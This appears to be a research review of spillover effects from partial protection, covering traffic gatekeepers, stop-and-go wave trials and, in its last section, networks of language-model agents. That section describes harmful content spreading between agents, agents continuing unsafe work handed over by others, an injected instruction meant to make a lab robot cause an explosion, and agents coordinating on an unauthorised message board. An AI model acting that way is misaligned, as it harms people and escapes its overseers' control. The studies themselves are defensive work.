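The simulated gatekeeper has complete information about the traffic within range, and its forecasts don't depend on noisy sensor data. A gatekeeper on a real road would have to make estimates about hidden vehicles and other drivers' intentions. Walters and colleagues leave this uncertainty to future experiments, where the part of the CRE formula that they dropped would matter.

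The researchers also chose a reckless default driver. They made collisions common enough to study and started every protected car as a Hotshot, because this gave the gatekeepers more to correct. They admit this "may seem odd", but add that Hotshot is not a bad model of normal driving in many parts of the world. The default driver can matter a great deal. In the simulated road corridor of *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026), the baseline risk was 13 to 18 times as high with aggressive human drivers as with cautious ones. A gatekeeper that prevents many crashes among Hotshots might therefore prevent few among ordinary drivers.

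The researchers also set the threshold of 2 by hand, along with the weights for speed, collisions and closeness. The threshold has meaning only on this scale, since doubling every loss would double the CRE too. A lower threshold would keep cars in Defensive mode for longer, which would probably reduce both crashes and speed. The paper gives results for only one threshold, so readers can't tell whether others would have worked as well.

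The experiment also lacks a useful third baseline, in which four egos drive defensively all the time and the other eight stay Hotshot. If this prevented as many crashes as four gatekeepers did, the safety benefit would come from having some careful drivers on the road, and the gatekeepers' forecasts would improve only speed.

### A rerun that would measure the spillover

Walters and colleagues have published their code, which another researcher could use to settle the main uncertainty. The simulation would need to record each car's first crash and whether the car was a protected ego, an unprotected ego or part of the background traffic. Each run should continue after a crash so that it also records other cars' later crashes.

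The researcher would then pick four egos at random in each of the 1,200 starting positions and run the traffic twice, once with gatekeepers in those four and once without. The other eight egos would start in the same places both times. The spillover would be positive if fewer of those eight crashed when the four had gatekeepers, and negative if more did. The same comparison for the twelve background cars would show whether the benefit reached drivers outside the fleet.

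The original number of runs may be enough. If each unprotected ego has a 10% chance of crashing, 1,200 runs with gatekeepers and 1,200 without could reliably detect a fall as small as about 1.2 percentage points when the eight cars in a run crash independently, or about 3.4 points when they always crash together. Starting both runs from the same positions should make smaller falls detectable, as would adding more runs.

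Running the simulation with one, two, six and eight gatekeepers would also show how the spillover grows with coverage. Switching off the averaging between neighbours would separate the benefit of having gatekeepers from the benefit of letting them communicate.

### How risk changes with coverage in other simulations

Many other researchers have varied the share of automated cars in simulated traffic. Most replace human drivers altogether instead of adding a monitor, and most count *conflicts*, near misses in which two vehicles come within a few seconds of colliding. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about gatekeepers, but they span many more levels of coverage.

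*Advancing safety through connected and autonomous vehicles* (Taheri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 49 studies published between 2015 and 2024. The table compares its corrected estimates with the pairwise benchmarks for two-sided and one-sided protection that never fails.

| Coverage | Fall in conflicts, combined studies | Fall if both vehicles need protection | Fall if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
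| 10% | 2.8% | 1% | 19% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 4% | 36% |
| 30% | 8.0% | 9% | 51% |
| 40% | 9.4% | 16% | 64% |
| 90% | 39.4% | 81% | 99% |

At every level, the percentage drop in conflicts is smaller than the percentage of cars that are automated, so these averages cannot show that human-driven cars became safer. They also don't support the idea that a few protected vehicles bring a disproportionate benefit.

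The estimates could be too high or too low. The search required a phrase such as "safety improve" or "safety enhance", so it may have missed studies that found harm, although Taheri and colleagues apply a standard correction for missing studies. Their weighting could push the estimates down because it wrongly treats a fall in conflicts as the share of simulation runs with some outcome, which makes small effects look more precise than large ones. Before a later adjustment narrows the gap, a study that found a 1% fall gets about 25 times the weight of a study of the same size that found a 50% fall. For a study that found an increase, the formula requires the square root of a negative number, so it produces no weight.

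Some simulations suggest that a fleet could become more dangerous before it becomes safer as the share of automated vehicles grows. *Assessing Traffic-Flow Safety at Various Levels of Autonomous-Vehicle Market Penetration* simulated a 640-metre stretch of American freeway, where conflicts increased until 30% of vehicles were autonomous and decreased from 40% onward. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (2025) counted cases in which one vehicle reached a spot too soon after another had left it. These rose to 3.7% when about 43% of vehicles were automated, then fell to 0.9% at high coverage.

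In other simulations, the benefit levelled off. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025), safety violations fell by 9.3% at 20% coverage and 13.0% at 40%, with no further improvement at 60%. But the results varied widely between the 20 runs at each level. The 13.0% fall is only about twice the standard error of the average at 40% coverage, even ignoring uncertainty in the baseline, so the difference between 9.3% and 13.0% may be due to chance.

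Automating every vehicle may still leave most conflicts in place. The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025) summarises a model of the city with about 25% fewer conflicts when all vehicles were automated than when all had human drivers. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found fewer collisions when traffic was lighter, when straight-through routes replaced left turns, and when robot vehicles, rather than traffic lights, controlled more of the junctions.

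### What happens to the unprotected drivers

Unprotected drivers can benefit by getting more time to react. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, simulated emergency braking on a motorway with traffic moving at 130 kilometres per hour. They assumed that a driver without a warning system takes 2.5 seconds to react when the car ahead brakes, and that a driver with sensors that detect the braking and sound a warning takes 0.85 seconds, including the time the sensors need.

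If three cars are in a line and the first brakes hard, the third driver can't see it and must wait for the second car to brake. The two delays add up. Under these assumptions, the third driver starts to brake after the following times:

| | Third car has no sensors | Third car has sensors |
|---|---|---|
| **Second car has no sensors** | 5.0 seconds | 3.35 seconds |
| **Second car has sensors** | 3.35 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

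Sensors in the second car help the unprotected third driver as much as sensors in the third car would. They give that driver an extra 1.65 seconds, in which a car at this speed travels about 60 metres. This positive spillover needs no communication between the cars. It disappears if the second car brakes first, because its sensors then detect nothing that would help the driver behind.

Lucas-Estañ and colleagues also simulated radio warnings, which can reach the third car directly. But a radio warning works only if both the braking car and the receiving car have radios. The chance of detecting a braking car by radio therefore rose roughly with the square of coverage, while the chance of detecting it by sensor rose roughly in proportion to coverage. Radios prevented more collisions than sensors only when coverage was above 20%.

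Designers can create a larger spillover by letting unprotected cars receive warnings. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) studied connected cars that share what their sensors detect around obstacles. When only connected cars could use this information, most cars had to be connected before the benefit was large. When other cars could also receive warnings, connecting 25% of cars was better than connecting 75% to 90% without those warnings. The other cars would still need a receiver, so they would no longer be fully unprotected, but a receiver may cost much less than a full set of sensors.

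Unprotected drivers may also change how they drive. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator with different shares of automated trucks. As that share rose from 20% to 80%, the time people spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1% of their car-following time. The kind of vehicle they were following explained the change, so they may not have become more careful in general. The longer gaps seem to benefit human drivers, but don't by themselves show that they had fewer near misses.

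*Comprehensive safety assessment in mixed fleets with connected and automated vehicles* (2020), an older simulation that evaluated the crashes of conventional vehicles, found that more automated vehicles led to greater exposure to critical events but less severe crashes. Whether unprotected drivers benefit depends on how much less severe the crashes are. For example, if critical events became 20% more common, the average harm in each would have to fall by at least 17% to keep total harm from rising.

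Most simulations would miss any change in human behaviour because they give human drivers fixed habits. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) found surprisingly few methods that model how human drivers and automated cars adapt to each other, and no large datasets that follow human drivers over time at different levels of coverage. The simulation by Walters and colleagues also leaves out this adaptation. Its unprotected cars cannot learn that some of their neighbours now give way more easily, so it cannot show whether they would exploit this.

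### Protecting a whole scene or one car at a time

The gatekeepers in that simulation share their risk scores but don't coordinate which car goes first. Sharing scores may be enough on a motorway, but at a junction two cautious cars can each wait for the other. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that plans for all the automated cars in danger at once.

CoSafe runs on a roadside computer that receives each automated car's position and intended path. It predicts the next three seconds and looks for cars that are likely to collide, ignore a stop signal, stand still for no reason, or get stuck in a *deadlock*, where each car waits for another in a circle. It leaves the safe cars alone. For the others, it generates several possible paths, searches for a combination in which none of the cars conflict, and sends each car its path. If it can't find a better combination, they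 all brake.

In tests on 46 simulated routes with seven different driving systems, CoSafe reduced total safety violations from 492 to 60, or by 87.8%. ARGUS, an existing monitor that takes over one car at a time using only what that car can detect, was also tested with three of the driving systems. The table gives the total violations for those three systems.

| | Collisions | Missed stop signals | Deadlocks | Cars standing still for no reason |
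|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 296 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| ARGUS, each car separately | 61 | 2 | 40 | 14 |
| CoSafe, all endangered cars together | 20 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

ARGUS prevented 79% of the collisions but almost tripled the number of deadlocks. Each car made a reasonable move to avoid a crash, but together the cars blocked the road. Stopping is usually safer than colliding, but a deadlock delays everyone waiting behind it as well as the cars in it.

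Wang and colleagues then replaced parts of CoSafe to see which ones mattered. In the worst-performing version, CoSafe still warned the cars, but each endangered car chose its own best path. With one driving system, this version led to 82 collisions, compared with 21 without any monitor. This is probably because each car checked its new path against the cars CoSafe was leaving alone, but not against the new paths of other endangered cars. A simple order of priority reduced collisions to 18, and the full joint search reduced them to 2. So a monitor that steers cars onto new paths can do harm if it doesn't account for other monitors doing the same, although ARGUS shows that independent monitors can still prevent most collisions.

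CoSafe protects all of the two to eight automated cars on each route, so it doesn't test partial coverage. Human-driven cars, cyclists and pedestrians share the road without protection, but the paper doesn't report their safety separately. Another test mixed three driving systems on the same routes, and total violations fell from 79 to 17, but CoSafe again protected every automated car.

In the test closest to partial coverage, 30% of the roadside computer's messages never arrived, and a car that missed a message followed its own plan. Collisions rose only from 2 to 3, compared with 21 without CoSafe. But a car that missed one message would probably receive another a moment later, whereas a car without the equipment would never receive any.

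Independent monitors can conflict only when protected cars meet, which seldom happens when coverage is low. An early trial of independent gatekeepers could therefore look successful without revealing the deadlocks that arise at higher coverage. CoSafe's developers could test for this by disconnecting some of the automated cars on each route, since the system already plans around vehicles it doesn't control. Counting violations separately for connected and disconnected cars would also measure the spillover.

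## Track and motorway trials with a few controlled cars

In a traffic simulation, the programmer decides how drivers behave. Researchers have also tested controlled cars among real drivers, first on a closed track and later on a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. In both places, the human-driven cars moved more smoothly even though nobody had modified them. These trials are the most direct physical evidence of a spillover between vehicles, but they measured speed, braking and fuel use, not crashes.

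### How a jam forms without an obstacle

When cars are close together and one slows slightly, the driver behind reacts late and has to brake a little harder. The next driver brakes harder still, and eventually a car stops. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road. Traffic engineers call this a *stop-and-go wave*. Japanese researchers led by Yuki Sugiyama demonstrated it in 2008 with about 20 cars on a circular track, where waves formed without any junction, obstacle or lane change.

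A single car can absorb such a wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic. Suppose the car ahead alternates between five seconds at 10 metres per second and five seconds at 4. A driver who copies it passes the wave on, but one who holds a steady 7 metres per second covers the same distance in the same time. The gap ahead grows by 15 metres while the leader is fast and shrinks by 15 metres while it is slow, and the drivers behind follow a car moving at a constant speed.

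### The ring-track experiment

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this idea on a single-lane ring 260 metres in circumference. They ran two experiments with 21 cars and one with 22. One car could control its own speed, though a person always steered it, and University of Arizona employees drove the others. The researchers told these drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves. A camera in the centre tracked every car, and onboard devices recorded fuel use.

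In Experiment A, the controlled car followed a rule called FollowerStopper. An observer chose a target speed, which the car held whenever it had enough room. If it wasn't closing on the car ahead, it needed a gap of 6 metres to hold that speed, slowed at shorter gaps, and was to stop at 4.5 metres. If it was closing at 3 metres per second, these distances rose to 15 and 7.5 metres.

The researchers let a wave develop before switching the controller on, then varied the target speed. The table gives averages over all 21 cars. Speed variation is the standard deviation of speed, and flow is the number of cars passing a point per hour.

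| Start of phase | What happened | Speed variation (m/s) | Heavy braking (events per car per km) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | All cars under human control | 1.87 | 1.66 | 18.8 | 1,809 |
| 79 s | Wave appears | 3.31 | 8.58 | 24.6 | 1,827 |
| 126 s | Controller on, target 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 3.45 | 18.0 | 1,780 |
| 222 s | Target 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 0.21 | 15.0 | 1,915 |
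| 292 s | Target 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 0.12 | 14.1 | 2,085 |
| 347 s | Target 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 2.50 | 17.7 | 1,952 |
| 415 s | Target 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 0.31 | 16.7 | 1,938 |
| 463 s | Controller off | 1.44 | 2.95 | 17.4 | 2,133 |

At 8 metres per second, the controlled car was faster than the traffic around it. It kept closing the gap to the car ahead and having to slow down, so a wave formed again. The method therefore depends on a good estimate of the average speed.

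Heavy braking fell by 98.6% from the wave to the best phase. Only one of the 21 cars in these averages was controlled, so nearly all of that fall must have come from the human-driven cars, unless the controlled car had braked far more often than the others during the wave.

Stern and colleagues' main figures compare the phase with the wave to the best phase under control:

| Experiment | Speed variation | Heavy braking | Fuel use | Flow |
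|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: automatic, with a target from an observer | −80.8% | −98.6% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| B: trained human driver | −49.5% | −76.2% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| C: automatic, with no outside information | −54.7% | −74.4% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

The best phase of Experiment A overstates the overall improvement. Over the whole time the controller was on, heavy braking averaged about 1.5 events per kilometre, weighted by distance. That was 82% lower than during the wave, and fuel use was about a third lower. These improvements are still large, but they only return braking to roughly its level before the wave appeared.

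In Experiment B, a trained driver held a target speed without any automation. The benefit therefore came from steadier driving, which either a person or a computer can provide. In Experiment C, the car set its own target by averaging its speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. A second wave formed while this controller was on but later died down.

There were only three runs, so the waves might have faded by themselves or the drivers might have learned to avoid them. Experiment B provides the best evidence against these explanations. When the trained driver went back to driving normally, heavy braking rose to 9.43 events per kilometre, close to the 9.50 recorded before. The wave also returned in Experiment A, but it was weaker than before. Experiment C ended with the controller still on, so it doesn't show whether the wave would have returned.

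A ring also makes the task easier, because a wave that gets past the controlled car comes round to it again. On an open road, the car meets each wave only once. With only 20 or 21 other cars on the track, the experiment couldn't show how far behind the controlled car the benefit would reach.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a research consortium whose members included engineers from Nissan, Toyota and General Motors, tested the idea on a motorway. It put 100 controlled cars into ordinary traffic on a stretch of Interstate 24 that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The project's final report, *CIRCLES*, gives the controlled cars' local coverage as "upwards of 2%".

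*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a central server sent each controlled car a target speed. To set it, the server combined the speeds that these cars reported every second with commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged across all lanes. In 97 of the 100 cars, a computer then changed the speed and gap settings of the ordinary cruise control, as if pressing the buttons on the steering wheel. The manufacturer's system still controlled acceleration and braking, including when another car cut in.

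Most of these cars used a controller that had learned by trial and error in simulation. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, report that early versions, rewarded for saving the controlled car's own fuel, often increased its fuel use, and that even those that saved fuel did not help traffic as a whole. The researchers then rewarded the controller for saving fuel across the controlled car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it, as a single owner of all 25 cars would. In simulation, fuel economy improved by 20% for the whole group and 27% for the controlled car. The researchers had also given the controller more information and a longer planning horizon, so the new reward may not explain all of the gain.

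In a simulation based on Interstate 24 traffic, the final controller improved fuel economy by 9.1% when it ran on 4% of vehicles. One of its two components cut speeds by 27.5% in free-flowing traffic, so the team used that component only below 60 miles per hour.

### One car and one wave

The clearest field measurement comes from a single car. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analysed a Toyota that drove through rush-hour traffic on the morning of 16 November, using a hand-designed controller that could set its acceleration directly. The researchers could also track the human-driven cars, using the project's 276 roadside cameras along 4.2 miles of the motorway.

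When the Toyota met a stop-and-go wave, it kept a fairly steady speed while the cars ahead stopped and started. The variance of speed was 19.6 for cars up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 for cars up to 400 metres behind, which is 52% lower. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the measure used on the ring, so the standard deviation was about 31% lower behind the Toyota, compared with falls of 50% to 81% on the ring.

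The benefit faded with distance:

| Cars included behind the Toyota | Speed variance compared with cars up to 1,400 m ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

Each row includes all the cars in the rows above it, so the figures for longer distances include the smoother cars near the Toyota and understate how rough the traffic had become farther back. The result at 1,400 metres also depends on which cars are used for comparison. Variance there was still 17% lower than among cars within 600 metres ahead. The paper's introduction claims a 50% reduction over 1.4 kilometres behind the car, but its figures support that only up to about 600 metres.

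If each controlled car smoothed traffic for 600 metres behind it, the share of controlled cars in this trial would leave gaps in the protection. With one car in 50 controlled and cars in a lane 25 metres apart, the controlled cars would be 1,250 metres apart on average. Even if they were evenly spaced, each would smooth only about half the distance back to the next one.

The analysis also covers only one wave. Cars ahead and behind met it at different times and places, so it might have weakened even without the Toyota. To check this, Hayat and colleagues looked two lanes over, where the wave continued through the same stretch of road. This makes a natural decline less likely, but they only show the comparison in a diagram and don't measure the difference. Several runs with the controller on and off, in random order, would be much stronger evidence.

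### Uncertain results for the whole fleet

The team had hoped to improve the energy efficiency of motorway traffic by at least 10%, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) quoted a claim that the benefits apply to all vehicles on the road and said that one controlled car could influence up to 20 others, but the team still had months of data analysis to do at that point.

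The final report's abstract states the aim of saving fuel for all traffic but gives no measured saving. BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by Berkeley researchers, says the field tests suggest energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. The figure is second-hand and applies to nearby cars, so it doesn't establish a saving for the traffic as a whole.

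*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) used 40 days of data from the same cameras, with more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories. It calculated that smoothing the waves could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 10% to 14%, depending on the lane, and nitrogen oxides by 29% to 36%. These figures are potential reductions and do not measure the effect of the 100 cars. The paper leaves it to future field tests to measure any benefits that emerge when many vehicles smooth traffic together.

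Not every automated car smooths traffic. The CIRCLES final report cites studies that found negative effects from ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares a platoon of 25 human-driven cars in Hefei, China, with commercial automated systems to calculate the extra fuel and emissions those systems cause. If carmakers design automated cars only for their passengers' comfort and safety, a road with many of these cars could therefore have more traffic waves than a road with none.

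### When other drivers take the gap

A car needs an open gap to absorb a wave, but on a motorway other drivers can move into that gap. In the earlier example, the steady car's gap grew by 15 metres. If a 5-metre car cuts in and stays 7 metres behind the leader, it takes up 12 of those 15 metres. When the traffic ahead slows to 4 metres per second, the steady car uses up the remaining 3 metres in one second and has to brake, which may start a new wave. Drivers who cut in are exploiting a cautious neighbour, much as pedestrians might exploit a car that always stops for them.

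Stern and colleagues warned that large gaps might encourage lane changes and make the method less effective. They also noted that a driver who changes lanes leaves a gap behind, which can help dampen waves in the old lane. Their ring had only one lane and no exits, so they couldn't test either effect. The 2026 emissions estimate allows gaps of up to 0.1 miles (about 160 metres), which could tempt many drivers in heavy traffic to move into them.

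Lee and colleagues describe software that the motorway team used in cars with direct control of acceleration to prevent needlessly hard braking after a safe cut-in. In one example, a car moved in 65 metres ahead and the main controller commanded a sharp slowdown, but the software smoothed the response over 2.9 seconds. The software did not intervene if the cut-in was dangerous. On the Toyota that Hayat and colleagues studied, a close cut-in could switch the controller off, and the driver then had to restore the gap before switching it back on.

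### From braking to crashes

Crashes are too rare for trials of this size to measure. The 21 cars in Experiment A drove about 80 kilometres in total. On the motorway, 150,000 vehicles a day over 4.2 miles would cover about a million vehicle-kilometres daily. At one crash per million kilometres, there would be about five crashes in five full days, and even if that number halved, the drop would be hard to tell from chance. The researchers instead measured changes in speed and braking, which happen all the time.

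It is reasonable to connect these measures with safety, because a car can hit the one ahead only if it is going faster, and each time a driver brakes, the driver behind may react too late. If every heavy braking event carried the same risk, 80% fewer of these events would mean 80% fewer crashes resulting from them.

But heavy braking events are unlikely to all carry the same risk. Suppose 95% of them are routine and together cause only 5% of crashes. A controller that removed only the routine events would cut heavy braking by 95% but crashes by 5%. Stern and colleagues probably counted many routine events as heavy braking, because they set the threshold from the typical variation in deceleration while waves were present. That threshold doesn't identify near misses, and the cars were moving at only about 25 kilometres per hour.

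Smoother traffic can also be faster. In the best phase of Experiment A, average speed was 14% higher than during the wave, so a car hitting a stationary object at that speed would have about 30% more kinetic energy. Collisions between moving cars might be milder, because their speeds differed less. On a motorway, extra lane changes could add sideways collisions that would not show up in braking counts or speed variation.

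## Experiments with networks of language-model agents

The Toyota on Interstate 24 smoothed traffic for several hundred metres behind it, but the benefit faded farther back. Harm can spread much further among software agents, because an agent that takes in harmful content may pass it on to others, which may pass it on again. A defence can spread the same way. In one simulation, protecting about 3% of the agents led nearly all the others to recover.

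### How harm passes between agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text and decides which actions to take, such as sending messages, editing files or running code. Anything it reads can influence its next action, including messages from other agents, shared files and notes it saved earlier. If one agent writes a harmful plan into a shared file, a second may treat the plan as part of its own work, act on it and write it down again for a third. A plan saved in an agent's notes can also outlast the conversation in which it began.

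In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish between inventing a harmful plan and adopting someone else's. A July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board partly prompted their work. They tested agents in 20 scenarios, using four model set-ups. The agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases on normal tasks, and in 40% to 95% of cases when the researchers told them to continue half-finished unsafe work. The rates for continuing unsafe work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the harmful result directly.

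An agent that almost never misbehaves by itself may therefore continue unsafe work that another agent started. But the researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe work and tested only one handover at a time, so the results don't show that harm would keep spreading from agent to agent.

Removing the attacking agents may not stop the harm. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences, one that dealt only with the attacking agents and one that also dealt with the agents they had already persuaded. Under the first defence, the success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for attacks through memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools.

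### A cure that spreads

In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 128 agents that could read text and images. Each agent had an album of ten images and remembered its last three chats. In every round, the simulation randomly paired 64 questioners with 64 responders. Each questioner sent its responder a question and the image from its album that best fitted its recent chats. The responder answered and added the image to its own album, replacing the oldest one.

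The attack starts with one agent that has a harmful image in its album. Agents tend to choose this image ahead of others, and it makes them produce violent text. If r is the share of agents infected, this equation describes the spread:

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

Here β is the probability that an infected questioner infects a healthy responder, and γ is the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The first term is halved because only half of the infected agents are questioners. If β is greater than 2γ, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If β is less than 2γ, the infection dies out because each infected agent infects fewer than one other before it recovers.

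Suppose β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, so that the infection settles at 75% of agents. If four of the 128 agents were immune but did nothing more to protect the others, it would settle at about 72% of all agents. Among the unprotected agents, the infected share would fall only from 75% to 74%. As with vaccines, ending the infection this way would require high coverage, in this case 75%.

Cowpox avoids this problem by making the protection contagious. A protected agent asks a language model whether its replies are harmful. If one is, the agent replaces the image that prompted it with a *cure*, a harmless image adjusted so that agents that have recently produced harmful text will choose it over the harmful one. Unprotected agents then pass the cure on in their ordinary chats. An agent with the cure in its album is immune until newer images push the cure out.

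Whether the cure eliminates the infection depends on two probabilities: ε, the chance that a cured questioner converts an infected responder, and η, the chance that an infected questioner converts a cured responder. Let c be the share of agents with the cure and r the share infected. The two kinds of meeting are equally common, so in each round εrc/2 of the population goes from infected to cured and ηrc/2 goes from cured to infected. Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove that if ε is greater than η, the infection eventually disappears and every agent ends up with the cure. The proof assumes a large population, agents that never forget, and a cure that converts healthy agents as easily as infected ones.

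This condition does not include the number of protected agents. Once one agent has made a working cure, the others can spread it, so protection here is close to the best-shot rule, under which one agent's effort can be enough for the whole group. Having more protected agents mainly makes the cure appear sooner.

### Four protected agents out of 128

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested Cowpox against four versions of the attack, with two ways of making the cure. The table gives the range of results for all 128 agents.

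| | No protected agents | Four protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share infected at one time | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Share infected at round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Share infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

The researchers report that over 95% of infected agents recovered. They don't give separate results for unprotected agents, but the average is enough to prove a spillover. The four protected agents were only 3.1% of the population, so they can't account for most of the drop of more than 90 percentage points in the share infected at round 50.

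However, most agents had already produced harmful output at least once before the cure reached them. Against three of the four attacks, every agent was infected by round 32 when none had protection. With Cowpox, between ten and thirteen agents had avoided infection by then. At most four of those were protected, so at least six unprotected agents, or about 5% of all unprotected agents, also avoided it. Quick recovery may be good enough if the harm is offensive text that nobody acts on, but a single infection may do all the damage if the agent can delete files or transfer money.

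The cure arrives late because a protected agent must encounter the harmful image before it can respond. When ten unprotected agents are infected, about five of them ask questions in a given round. The chance that at least one of those five meets a protected agent is about 15% with four protected agents in the system and about 49% with sixteen. In the experiment, sixteen protected agents, or 12.5% of the total, lowered the peak infection rate from 100% without protection to nearly 40%. The infection also became less contagious about ten rounds earlier. With four protected agents in a larger system of 512, the infection rate peaked later and higher.

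The monitor inside each protected agent did not have to be very accurate. On single replies, it missed harmful output in 12.5% of test cases and raised a false alarm in 2.8%. A protected agent that misses the harmful image once will probably see it again, and with so few monitors there are few false alarms. By contrast, a gatekeeper in a car may have only one chance to prevent a crash.

Some immunity also carried over to a second attack. In a longer run, the attacker released a new version of the harmful image at round 65, designed to beat the cure. It spread, but its peak was much lower than the original's.

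The exact figures may not be reliable. Nearly all of them correspond to a whole number of agents out of 128, which suggests that each comes from a single run rather than an average of several. For two of the attacks without Cowpox, the paper reports that 61% of agents were infected at round 16 but only 44% had ever been infected by then, which is impossible. Still, the difference at round 50 is so large that errors of this size would not change the conclusion.

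### The price of giving everyone the same cure

A cure that works by getting every agent to choose it also makes the agents more alike. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, argue that Cowpox suppresses the harmful behaviour without restoring the agents to their original state. Wu, Zhang and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the problem. Their protected agents tended to send out only one or two cures, which could make conversations monotonous.

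Ma and colleagues measured the variety of the agents' image choices with *entropy*, which is high when agents choose many different images about equally often and zero when they all choose the same one. They added up the entropy over 64 rounds and compared the total with that of an unattacked system. The attacked system's total was 27% to 29% of the unattacked system's without a defence, and 41% to 60% with Cowpox.

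By another of the paper's measures, the agents' chats under Cowpox were about as varied as in the system without an attack, although their average content had shifted. So the loss of variety was mainly in which images the agents chose. That loss would matter a lot for agents meant to produce independent ideas, and much less for agents that process invoices.

This drawback can affect every agent, including one that would never have encountered the harmful image, so protection here has a negative externality as well as a positive one. The cure also changes the albums of agents whose owners never agreed to it. A company that runs all 128 agents can weigh that drawback against the benefit, but on an open network some owners might object to receiving altered images, even helpful ones.

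Ma and colleagues propose an alternative that works inside each agent and spreads nothing to other agents. Before a real chat, the agent simulates conversations between several invented characters. If these characters keep choosing the same image and giving similar answers, the agent treats itself as infected. It then deletes its newest image or, if the infection seems older, repeatedly splits its album in half to find the image responsible.

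With this defence, at most seven of the 128 agents (5.47%) ever became infected, and in most tests none did. The system also kept all of its normal variety in the main experiments. However, the simulated conversations doubled the running time at the recommended setting. In a separate test, the clean-up removed 97.7% of the harmful images but also deleted about a fifth of the harmless ones.

Ma and colleagues installed the defence in every agent, so they did not test partial coverage. If only four of the 128 agents had it, they would probably act like the immune agents in the earlier calculation, which lowered the others' infection rate by about one percentage point. A defence that does not spread between agents avoids the loss of variety, but it lacks the mechanism that let Cowpox help so many agents at 3% coverage.

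Ma and colleagues also reran Cowpox, starting with four infected agents. With the original model and an attack as strong as one in the original tests, 94.5% of agents became infected at some point, and at most 41% were infected at once. Wu, Zhang and colleagues had reported peaks of 69% and 71% for that attack. With three other models, every agent became infected at some point and the peaks were between 74% and 83%, though the paper gives identical figures for two of those models. These differences are another reason to treat the size of the peak as uncertain. Both teams found that most agents became infected before Cowpox protected them.

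### Warning the neighbours in a simulated laboratory

Agents can also protect one another by sending warnings in plain language. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and a robot engineer. Once the agents were working normally, the researchers sent one of them an instruction intended to make the laboratory robot cause an explosion. They counted a run as robust if no agent told the robot to cause one.

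The researchers tried two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active form. One was a safety instruction. The other, which they call a "vaccine", was a false memory of having dealt safely with a different malicious request. The agent remembered refusing the request in the passive form, and refusing it and then warning its colleagues in the active form. The table gives the average over five models, with 36 runs for each model and defence.

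| Defence | Robust runs |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% |
| Instruction to resist and act against the spread | 87.8% |
| Memory of refusing and warning colleagues | 90.0% |

The researchers gave each defence to all seven agents, so the experiment measures the overall effect of moving from no coverage to full coverage. It cannot establish whether the rise from 83.3% to 90.0% came from warnings spilling over from one agent to another, because there were no unprotected agents to compare.

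GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the five models, accounts for the whole gap between the average results for the two memories. Without a defence, 50.0% of its runs were robust. The memory of refusing made no difference, while the memory of warning colleagues raised the figure to 86.1%. The averages for the other four models work out at 91.7% with the memory of refusing and 91.0% with the memory of warning.

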